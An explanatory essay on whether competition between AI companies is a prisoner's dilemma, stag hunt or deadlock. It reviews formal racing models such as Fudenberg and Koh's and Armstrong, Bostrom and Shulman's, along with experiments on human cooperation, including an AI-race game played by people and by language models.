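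If a company that races alone in the worked example gains 50 points instead of 5, and its rival loses 50, racing is the better choice unless it adds more than 50 percentage points to the risk. When the risk with one racer is 9 per cent, the payoffs for T, R, P and S become 41, −2, −10 and −59, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The chicken case does too. Someone who thinks that first place is decisive can therefore call the race a prisoner's dilemma without knowing how much risk each racer adds.

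In *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, the economist Kaushik Basu applies the prisoner's dilemma to companies and agrees with Amodei that the industry needs to coordinate.

### The case that it is not

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, criticises the arguments of Aschenbrenner and a more recent writer, Hunter Ash. Ash argued that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without firing them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. He thinks the side that holds back cannot retaliate, so restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent.

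The essay derives the threshold from a few payoffs. If neither side builds a superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains *W* and the other loses *W*. The builder loses control with probability *q*, in which case both sides lose *D*. Building alone therefore has an expected value of (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). Above that level, a side that is sure the other will hold back should hold back too, and the game is a stag hunt.

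Ash's threshold of 50 per cent is right only if doom is as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The author notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10 per cent or more, so either of them is in a stag hunt if he thinks doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good.

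The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because a company can lose only if its rival races, and the threshold concerns what the company should do when its rival holds back. Executives who talk about the horror of a less careful company winning are explaining why they would not hold back alone, but they would not do so in a stag hunt either. To show that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they would have to say that they would race even if every rival stopped.

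One reader replied that winning might be worth far more than the essay assumes. For someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, building it quickly could mean living almost forever instead of dying. The author doubted that government leaders think this way but conceded that the heads of AI companies might. A chief executive with such hopes could therefore face a prisoner's dilemma at a level of risk that would put a government in a stag hunt.

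The same reader thought that losing might not be so bad if the winner shared most of one's values. The author agreed that this could produce deadlock when the risk is very low, but said it would not change the threshold. Another reader proposed a game in which anyone who builds superintelligence destroys everyone. The basic model matches this game only when doom is certain, but the author accepted that holding back could also be the best choice at lower probabilities if the loser's AI could cause a disaster too.

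A more serious problem is that the essay assumes both sides estimate the risk equally. Suppose that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that one company puts the risk at 20 per cent while its rival puts it at 5. The rival will race whatever the worried company does. The worried company knows this and races too, because in the essay's model a second racer adds no danger. One confident competitor can therefore keep everyone racing, even if all the others would gladly stop.

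### Turning one game into another

Companies and governments can also change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely, one for each of the five changes described earlier, but these factors do not all lead to the same game. The table shows the effect of each factor separately in the 6 per cent case, where T, R, P and S are −1, −2, −10 and −11.

| Factor | Change | Resulting game |
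|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company becomes surer that the other will hold back | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Shared upside | Both hold back: −2 becomes 0 | Stag hunt |
| Low advantage | Race alone: −1 becomes −3 | Stag hunt |
| Low exposure | Hold back alone: −11 becomes −9 | Chicken |
| Shared downside | Both race: −10 becomes −12 | Chicken |

As in any prisoner's dilemma, trust alone doesn't help here, but it becomes useful once restraint has a higher payoff or cheating has a lower one. In both stag hunts in the table, a company should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. In chicken, as Askell and colleagues mention in a footnote, trust has the opposite effect, because the surer a company is that its rival will give way, the more reason it has to race.

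Protecting a company that slows down alone therefore makes slowing down bearable, but it also lets rivals race, expecting somebody else to be careful. Combining low exposure with low advantage removes this problem, because holding back is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

Drug companies offer some evidence that payoffs can change this much. They also profit from reaching the market early, yet they have not abandoned safety testing. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers penalize them for failures. They add that cooperation is harder when two companies are nearly tied for the lead.

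The comparison with medicines works better for safety spending than for speed. A court can punish a company for releasing a harmful product, but it has no obvious reason to punish one for building a well-tested model very quickly, even if the speed of the whole industry creates the danger.

### The case that faster is better

Some people think there is no dilemma. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that AI could improve almost everything people care about and that companies should build it as fast as they can. He called the fear that it will kill everyone a category error. The economist Tyler Cowen argued the same year that nobody can foresee the results of such a large change, and that people who reason their way to a forecast of doom overestimate how well they can predict.

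On this view, delay also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a treatment that AI would have helped to find. In the worked example, racing by both companies adds 8 percentage points to the risk, which lowers each company's payoff by 8 points. If each gains more than 8 points from its own faster progress, both prefer the race. Someone who thinks the added risk is close to zero would reach the same conclusion even if the gain were small.

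Fudenberg and Koh cite both men for a different argument, that if one company slows down, a rival will press ahead. Someone who believes faster is better would want to race even if every rival stopped, so they don't need this argument themselves. But it is a good way to persuade people who are more afraid of AI, so an executive in a deadlock can sound just like one in a prisoner's dilemma.

A deadlock between companies may still be bad for everyone else. The companies keep much of the gain from racing, but a catastrophe would also harm billions of people who own no shares in them. Andreessen's case holds only if the public gains too. If the public doesn't gain, helping the companies reach an agreement won't solve the problem, because they don't want one.

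### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about how long a lead will last. American developers have so far stayed within a few months of each other, so coming first has not been decisive. Aschenbrenner could still be right, because his prediction is about AI systems that speed up their own development, which might turn a short lead into a permanent one. If leads remain short, a developer makes only a modest gain by racing while others hold back, and a stag hunt becomes a more plausible model of the race.

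People also disagree about where the danger comes from, and nobody has measured how much one more company adds to it. The amount may depend on how many companies are already racing. A company that joins five others probably adds less risk than one that starts a race, so an executive can sincerely believe both that the race is reckless and that quitting would achieve little.

How people weigh a catastrophe against the benefits of success depends partly on their values. A 60-year-old founder who hopes to live for centuries may weigh them differently from a parent who wants their children to have an ordinary future, even if the two agree on every probability.

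Beliefs about rivals matter as much as beliefs about AI. A company can ask its own leaders what they would do if everyone else held back, but it can't learn its competitors' answers that way. Seeing competitors race doesn't show whether they would still race if others held back.

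## When do formal models predict that competing companies will slow down?

In September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh proved that at a middle range of risk, two identical companies may race forever or hold back forever, depending only on what each expects the other to do. At lower risk both prefer to race, and at higher risk always racing is no longer worthwhile for either. Some earlier models give more pessimistic results, mainly because the companies in them choose once and cannot respond to a rival's restraint. All of these models are theoretical, and their numbers are only illustrative.

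### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

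Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If *n* teams all choose the same safety, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The two effects balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so teams choose that level, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. When the formula gives less than 1, doubling the number of teams halves the safety each chooses.

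The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 1. Dropping every precaution makes up for the largest possible gap in capability if *µ* is 1, and for half of that gap if *µ* is 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 1, two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *µ* = 1, five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| *µ* = 2, two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
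| *µ* = 2, five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and his co-authors expected extra teams to increase the danger, but were surprised that extra knowledge did too. When capabilities are public, the strongest team knows that the runner-up could overtake it by cutting corners, so it cuts its own safety just enough to make that not worthwhile for the runner-up. Its safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so it chooses complete safety when its lead is large and none when the two teams are tied. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the risk of cutting safety.

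Lower enmity makes disaster much less likely. If *e* falls to 0.5, the two teams in the first row choose complete safety when they are ignorant, and with public knowledge disaster occurs 42 per cent of the time instead of 67. An executive who fears human extinction should put *e* well below 1, unless they think a rival's success would be nearly as bad as extinction.

The model's weakest assumption is that each team chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can respond to what a rival does. A team can use information about its rivals to work out how much safety it needs to give up, but not to reward a rival for being careful. The result is therefore a poor argument for secrecy between companies that can react to each other.

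*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also assumes that companies choose only once. In the model, when more companies share the same pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

They also find a critical number of companies above which companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, much like the players in Tan's suicide region. Giving every company more resources always speeds up the race, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, extra resources may make AI safer in a market with few companies, because each can then invest more in both safety and speed.

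This model offers some support for a company slowing down on its own. If one company convincingly commits itself to more safety and less speed, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The hard part is making the commitment convincing. Anthropic's old pledge to pause might have convinced rivals if the company had not been free to drop it.

### Developers who copy what works

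*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 developers who race in pairs. They tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than calculate their best choice, and occasionally try a strategy at random. A careful developer works at speed 1 and gives up a small part of its earnings at every step. A careless one works at a higher speed *s*, but risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. A third type starts carefully and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

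When the final prize is large and close, the result depends on the speed advantage of careless developers, *s*, and on the risk of a setback. Suppose that careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, and that two careful developers share the prize and earn 1 each. Two careless developers finish sooner and earn 1.5 each if they avoid a setback. A careless developer that competes against a careful one takes the whole prize and earns 3 if it avoids a setback, while the careful one earns nothing.

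With a risk of *p*, two careless developers can expect 1.5 × (1 − *p*) each. This is less than the 1 that two careful developers each get when *p* is above 33 per cent, so above that level developers as a group do better by being careful. But carefulness spreads only if careful developers do better than careless ones in a mixed population. Against a rival who is equally likely to be either type, a careful developer averages 0.5 and a careless one averages 2.25 × (1 − *p*), so careful developers do better only when *p* is above 78 per cent.

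| Risk of a setback, at *s* = 1.5 | Better for developers as a group | What they end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Careless | Careless |
| 33% to 78% | Careful | Careless |
| Above 78% | Careful | Careful |

If carelessness multiplies a developer's speed by *s*, the boundaries are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). They rise to 67 and 89 per cent if it triples the developer's speed.

Han and colleagues call the middle region the dilemma zone, but at *s* = 1.5 it contains two different games. Up to a risk of 67 per cent, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer facing a careful rival expects to gain more by being careless than by being careful. From 67 to 78 per cent, they form a stag hunt, in which two careful developers have no reason to change, but carefulness does too badly against careless rivals to spread.

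Developers who copy their rivals don't change this result when the prize is close. They do better in a long race, where the earnings from each step matter more than the final prize. With a risk of 60 per cent, careless developers take over in a short race, but careful developers and those who copy their rivals do better in a long one.

Han and colleagues conclude that governments should regulate only in the dilemma zone. Above 78 per cent, rules would have no effect because developers are careful anyway. Below 33 per cent, rules could do harm by denying developers the benefits of going faster. In some long races, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging developers to take more risk.

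The advice against regulating low-risk races depends on whose losses count. In the main version of the model, a setback hurts only the careless developer. Han and colleagues report the same results when all the racers share the setback, but they still measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to the public. A 30 per cent chance of a disaster for the whole public would fall in the range where they warn against regulation. Their conclusion about low risk is reasonable for failed products and lost investments, but it should not be applied to catastrophes that mostly hurt other people. The model also assumes that developers copy successful neighbours, which is an odd way to describe a handful of large companies that study each other closely.

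### Two companies that can respond to each other

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which lies between the speed of a company that pauses (zero) and one that races (one). Companies that pace themselves also develop at speed *g*, so they stay level with safety knowledge.

Three more quantities determine the result. Each unit of a company's own capability raises its profits by *α*, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them by *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both companies earn more when both advance. The third quantity is the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur once capabilities are ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. The hazard may rise as capabilities get further ahead, so Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an *effective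 hazard*. This is the constant hazard that would give racing forever the same value as the changing hazard does, if capabilities start level with safety.

A company that races gains 1 − *g* in speed over one that paces itself. One cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is how much faster each company's profits grow if both race than if both pace themselves. This includes the rival's progress, which cancels part of the gain. The other cutoff is (1 − *g*)*α*, which is how much racing adds to a company's profit growth when its rival will race anyway.

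| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing; no lasting pacing from a level start |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing, and also pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing; always racing is not stable |

In the lowest range the companies are in a deadlock, so there is no agreement that a threat to punish cheating could protect. In the middle range their situation resembles a stag hunt. The model has no prisoner's dilemma as long as the companies start level with safety and can see each other, because there is then no range in which both would prefer pacing but can't sustain it.

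If *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and the effective hazard is 0.9, the hazard lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so both racing and pacing are stable. Fudenberg and Koh discount future profits at a rate of 3. At that rate, pacing together is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times a company's current profits, and racing together is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.3448 times its current profits.

The model has no fixed unit of time, so one unit can be treated as ten years. Companies then discount future profits at 30 per cent a year, and racing exposes them to a hazard of 9 per cent a year. Pacing together is worth four years of current profit, compared with about three years and five months for racing together.

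Fiercer competition can make restraint easier in this model. If *β* rises from 1 to 1.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1, or from 5 per cent a year to 1 per cent. Companies that mostly take customers from each other gain little when they all race, so even a small hazard makes pacing worthwhile. If better AI mostly enlarges the market for everyone, the hazard has to be larger before they will hold back.

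### How a race can be self-fulfilling

Fudenberg and Koh test what happens when a leader slows down alone. The leader's capability starts level with safety and 0.1 units ahead of its rival's. The leader develops at speed 0.5 and the rival at speed 1, so the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time (two years, if one unit is ten years). If the rival then keeps racing, the leader races too. Slowing down first is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the beginning.

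Slowing down lets the leader avoid an effective hazard of 0.9 for a while, but means giving up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α* = 1. The growth is worth slightly more than the safety, so the leader prefers to race. Its rival reasons the same way. Each company is right that slowing down alone would lose money, but only because the other believes the same thing.

However, the loss is small, at about 19 days of current profit on the ten-year scale. If the rival stopped racing once it had caught up and both then paced themselves, slowing down would be worth 0.370 to the leader, about three months' profit more than racing. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model know each other's strategies, but an executive who doesn't know the rival's strategy can use the same payoffs. Slowing down has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival will stop racing once it catches up is above about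 17 per cent.

That figure depends heavily on the hazard. With a hazard of 0.6, racing would be worth 0.385 to the same leader and slowing down only 0.370, even if it were certain that its rival would join it in slowing down. Two companies that started level could pace themselves at that hazard, but a leader would have to give up its advantage first, because in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium the company behind always races until it draws level, while the leader waits.

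Restraint is also harder when it starts late. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, and two equally advanced companies have already passed the safe point. They will wait for safety knowledge to catch up only if that takes less than about 15 months on the ten-year scale. If it takes longer, the lost growth and the danger during the wait outweigh the benefit, so they keep racing.

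Faster safety research can remove the equilibrium in which companies always race. In the same constant-hazard example, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff from 1 to 0.8. A hazard of 0.9 is then above the cutoff, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with the gap, racing may remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities.

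The model's least plausible assumption is that both companies know exactly where the safe limit is and agree on the danger beyond it. Real executives disagree about both. The model also assumes that the companies' actions don't affect *g*. Anthropic has argued that a company that pauses loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. If so, pausing would slow *g* down. Anthropic presumably hoped to speed *g* up when it moved engineers from capabilities to safety in November.

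The companies in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. This simplification makes the model too pessimistic. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### Capabilities that stay inside the company

All this assumes that each company can see how advanced the other's models are. In practice, a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag during which the rival can't see a new model, and the new model earns no profits and creates no danger.

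A company can now break its promise and race in secret until the first of its faster models comes out. By then the company leads by (1 − *g*) times the lag. The rival starts racing as soon as it finds out, but it never catches up because both are then at full speed. The table shows what cheating is worth in the earlier example, with a constant hazard of 9 per cent a year. Pacing together is worth 4 years of profit.

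| How long models stay hidden | Value of cheating, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| No lag | 3.4 |
| 3 years | 3.8 |
| 6 years | 4.0 |
| 10 years | 4.1 |

Pacing breaks down once AI models stay hidden for more than about six years. At a hazard of 6 per cent a year, that limit falls to about ten and a half months. Beyond the limit, both companies would still prefer that they both pace themselves, but each gains by cheating. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which does not arise in the formal model when all capabilities are visible.

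Openness does not guarantee restraint, because racing together is an equilibrium at every lag. But openness is unnecessary if the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff. A company then has no reason to race even if its rival does, so the companies can sustain pacing however long their models stay hidden.

A company that delays a release out of caution may make restraint harder for its rivals, who can no longer tell how far ahead it is. Anthropic reduced this problem with Mythos by describing the model's abilities in April, two months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator.

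The assumption that unreleased models create no danger is doubtful, since the break-in at Hugging Face involved a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. If unreleased models are dangerous too, a company that secretly speeds up is at risk sooner, which should make cheating somewhat less attractive. The public could also be in danger before anyone outside the company knows it has sped up.

### Restraint that a rival can't see

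A rival may also fail to notice that a company has stopped. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that can each stop developing a technology but can't restart. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both have stopped. If each company immediately sees what the other does, neither continues past the point where it would choose to stop if its rival had already stopped. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

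Now suppose that a company takes time to learn that its rival has stopped. In the meantime, the rival loses ground while the company that is still racing keeps creating danger for both. If the delay is long enough, stopping first isn't worthwhile, and racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. In one example, companies discount profits at 10 per cent a year, and a race has a 63 per cent chance of ending in disaster within a year. Racing until disaster is then an equilibrium if the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. The threshold is this long because the danger is so extreme, and it would be shorter for less patient companies.

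Even when news travels fast enough to rule out an endless race, each company would like the other to stop first, so both may go somewhat too far while they wait. They overshoot less when news travels faster.

Distrust has a larger effect. Each company may suspect that its rival won't stop under any conditions. If both think a reasonable rival is too unlikely, they race to disaster in every equilibrium, even when both are reasonable. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop together or race forever. When trust is high enough, a company is willing to stop first, and an endless race between two reasonable companies becomes less likely as trust rises.

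Faster news does not always help here. In the same example, suppose each company thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is reasonable. (The figure can be this low because the race is so dangerous.) The result depends on how long it takes, on average, to learn that a rival has stopped:

- More than about 28 months: stopping together at once is an equilibrium, and so is racing forever.
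- Between about 7 and 28 months: both race forever.
- Less than about 7 months: a company may gain by stopping first.

The middle case arises because, when news travels moderately fast, each company is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If both wait for proof, neither gets it. When news travels faster still, a company can stop first, confident that a reasonable rival will soon do the same. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore do harm if it only brings news up to the middle speed.

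The model's weakest assumption is that stopping is permanent, since every pause that AI companies announced in 2026 was temporary or open-ended. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that the limit on how far companies race no longer holds if they can start again. Threats to resume could prolong a race, or could lead companies to stop earlier.

The predictions also depend heavily on the assumption that stopping ends the danger. If existing systems leave behind a permanent risk of disaster, stopping benefits a company only by keeping that risk from growing. The company should then stop when the growth in profits from further development falls below *λ*′/(*r* + *λ*), where *λ* is the existing risk, *λ*′ is how fast further development increases it, and *r* is the rate at which the company discounts future profits.

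Suppose *λ*′ is 0.2, *r* is 0.1 and further development makes profits grow at a rate of 0.6. If the existing risk is 0.1, the threshold is 1, so the company stops. If the existing risk is 0.3, the threshold is 0.5, so the company carries on, because it has less of a future to protect. An executive who believes that today's models already put everyone at serious risk, and that a pause would not remove that risk, may therefore have less reason to stop than one who thinks most of the danger still lies ahead.

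## What makes people stop cooperating in experiments?

People in experiments mostly stop cooperating when they see someone else stop or expect someone else to. Their willingness to take risks seems to matter much less. The evidence comes from decades of games played for small sums and from one recent experiment that imitates an AI race.

### An AI race for a two-pound prize

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Han had also worked on the simulated race in *To regulate or not*, but in this experiment people made the choices.

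Participants joined through the online platform Prolific and earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. They played in pairs, each acting as a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development, then saw the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

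Unsafe choices exposed the winner, but not the losers, to a setback that would wipe out all the winner's earnings from the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had been unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent risk.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to affect how often they were unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

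The group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent was added later, and it chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time. But about 69 per cent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. Once the analysis controls for nationality and other personal characteristics, the difference between the two groups' choices is no longer statistically significant.

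### The same behaviour in different games

Although each round on its own is a deadlock, the race as a whole can be a different game. Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give the expected points for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe alone (T) | Both safe (R) | Both unsafe (P) | Safe alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
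| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

The game would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk were between about 13 and 51 per cent, so in this simplified form none of the groups played one.

The two stag hunts also require very different amounts of trust. At 60 per cent, always playing safe is the better choice only if a player thinks the rival is at least 68 per cent likely to do the same. At 90 per cent, it is the better choice even if the player thinks that likelihood is only 3 per cent. Yet the two groups behaved almost identically, so participants can't have been weighing these payoffs very closely.

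Real players could also mix safe and unsafe moves, which brings back a strong temptation to play unsafe. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90 per cent, and the rival always plays safe. A single unsafe move carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback, but it puts the player half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. The player's expected score rises from 59 to about 99, though few real markets reward such a small lead so generously.

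### Rivals' moves and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted, in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on. A search like this is more likely to turn up a coincidence than a test of a registered prediction is.

The clearest pattern is that players are more likely to choose unsafe right after their rival does. In the simpler versions of the analysis, an unsafe move by the rival more than doubles the odds that a player chooses unsafe next, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. The payoffs within a round cannot explain this, because an unsafe move earns 1.4 points more than a safe one whatever the rival does. Players were probably retaliating or trying to protect their place in the race.

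Some of this may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to be unsafe from the start, rather than from players reacting to each other. Such pairs would look as if they were copying each other. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance a kind of analysis that allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout. In that kind of analysis, the estimated effect on a player who has just played safe is less than half as large as in their full model, and it narrowly misses statistical significance.

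The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each extra step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. Among players who had just been unsafe, those further behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to be unsafe again. Fear of falling behind might therefore explain why players switch from safe to unsafe, but it does not explain why they stay unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these associations as cause and effect.

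Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5 did so 33 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent. The human average was 56 per cent, but people varied far more than separate runs of any one model. When the prompt described an executive with the greatest appetite for risk instead of the smallest, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

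These results are weak evidence of how people behave, and the models may not always have understood the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time. Pham and colleagues also repeated the main analysis of the human players and got nearly the same numbers, but they used the same data, so this checks the calculations and is not a replication.

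### People who cooperate if others do

There is much stronger evidence that people respond to rivals in kind than there is for any claim about AI races. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked players in a common-pot game how much they would put in for every possible average contribution by the others. About half, known as conditional cooperators, gave more when the others gave more. Around a third were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did.

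*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) used the same method with 188 people in Zurich. They played in groups of four, and each point in the pot returned only 0.4 points to the person who gave it. They then played ten more rounds in changing groups. People gave more if they expected others to give more, and also if an earlier test had shown that they cared about other people's earnings.

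A group made up mostly of conditional cooperators can still stop cooperating. Suppose three players each give whatever the other members gave on average in the previous round, and a fourth never gives anything. If the three start at 10 points each, they give 6.7 in the next round, then 4.4, then 3.0. None of them wanted to free ride, but each was matching an average that the free rider kept pulling down. Companies that hold back only as much as their rivals do would also hold back less and less if one developer kept racing, unless they left that developer out of the comparison.

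### Does the name of the game matter?

If people cooperate when they expect others to, anything that changes their expectations could change what they do, even the name of the game. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross tested this in *The Name of the Game* (2004). They had American students, and Israeli pilots and their instructors, play a prisoner's dilemma lasting several rounds. They told some players it was the "Community Game" and others it was the "Wall Street Game". The name influenced players' choices far more than people who tried to predict the results had expected. Players' reputations for being cooperative or competitive did not predict their choices.

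*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* puts the gap in cooperation between the two names at 34.6 percentage points, with only 48 participants, and lists later attempts to find the effect. Ellingsen and colleagues found a gap of 18.5 points among 448 participants, and Columbus and colleagues found 10.7 points among 204. De Haan and Van Veldhuizen compared "Community" with "Banker" among 52 participants and found 8.9 points less cooperation under "Community". Results are weaker in larger groups, where several studies found no clear effect. In the Zurich experiment, people gave more in the "Community" game than in the "Wall Street" game when they played ten rounds, but the name made no difference when they played once.

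The name effect is probably real in some two-player games, but the original figure is likely too high. The evidence for other small cues is weaker. Belaus, Reyna and Freidin (2018), in *Testing the effect of cooperative/competitive priming on the Prisoner's Dilemma*, could not reproduce an earlier finding that exposing people to ideas of cooperation or competition changes how they play. Their test had more statistical power than the original study, but they did not have the original study's materials.

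When a game's name does have an effect, it seems to change what people expect of each other, not how much they care. Ellingsen and colleagues also ran a version in which the second player saw the first player's move before choosing. The second player no longer had to guess, and the effect of the name disappeared.

This could also explain why the effect is sometimes reversed. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports higher contributions in a "Wall Street" game than in a "Community" game when one player moved before the others. The difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for players' beliefs about each other. The published version, *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (Cartwright and Drouvelis, 2024), reports two studies in which contributions were lowest in a "Community" game where the leader was called only a "first mover". The leaders in that game gave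 less, and their followers gave less in turn.

A name may also need enforcement to increase cooperation. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* compared moral labels for the choices with neutral ones. The moral labels increased cooperation only in an experiment where partners punished defection.

*Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes a 1974 experiment in which people cooperated more when told that a game stood for "international negotiations" than when told it stood for "economic bargaining". Calling AI development something other than a race would probably have much less effect on what the heads of AI companies expect from each other. They have years of evidence about one another, while a student who meets a stranger has little except the name to go on.

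### Separating fear from greed

Executives usually say they race out of fear, so it matters whether people cooperate once they have nothing to fear. In 1986 Robyn Dawes and colleagues studied groups that earned a bonus if enough members gave up some money. In one version, members got their money back if too few others gave, so they could not lose it for nothing. In another, once enough members had given, everyone else had to pay too, so nobody could gain by holding out. The refund increased cooperation less than the rule that made everyone pay.

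One explanation is that a refund still lets players benefit from others' contributions without giving anything themselves. A player who expects the refund to reassure everyone else has even more reason not to give. If company leaders think this way, protecting them from exploitation will do less to sustain cooperation than a rule that also binds those who hoped to profit from others' restraint.

The American television show *Friend or Foe?* accidentally removed most of the fear of cooperating. Two contestants who had won money together each secretly chose "friend" or "foe". If both chose "friend", they split the money. If only one chose "foe", that contestant took all of it, and if both did, they got nothing. Contestants whose partner chose "foe" therefore got nothing either way, so choosing "friend" lost them no money. Nearly half of contestants still chose "foe". Some may have wanted to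 avoid looking foolish on television, but greed is the simpler explanation.

The two results show that even when an executive's fear is sincere, it may not be the only obstacle to cooperation. Neither shows that greed matters more than fear in an AI race, where a company that holds back alone could lose far more than a contestant could.

### Talking and meeting again

David Sally found in a 1995 review of experiments going back to 1958 that letting players talk is among the most reliable ways to increase cooperation. The simplest version of the theory predicts that talking should make no difference.

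*The Threshold-of-the-Room Effect*, a lecture page at the University of Oregon, gives figures that suggest why talking helps. When people's contributions benefited their own group, 37 per cent cooperated without discussion and 79 per cent with it. When the benefit went to a different group, discussion raised cooperation only from 20 to 30 per cent. In another condition, people first believed their own group would benefit, but the money actually went to the other one, and discussion raised cooperation from 30 to 59 per cent. If talking had only helped people understand the payoffs, it should not have made them so much more generous to outsiders. They may have felt bound by what they had agreed, or started to think of themselves as a group.

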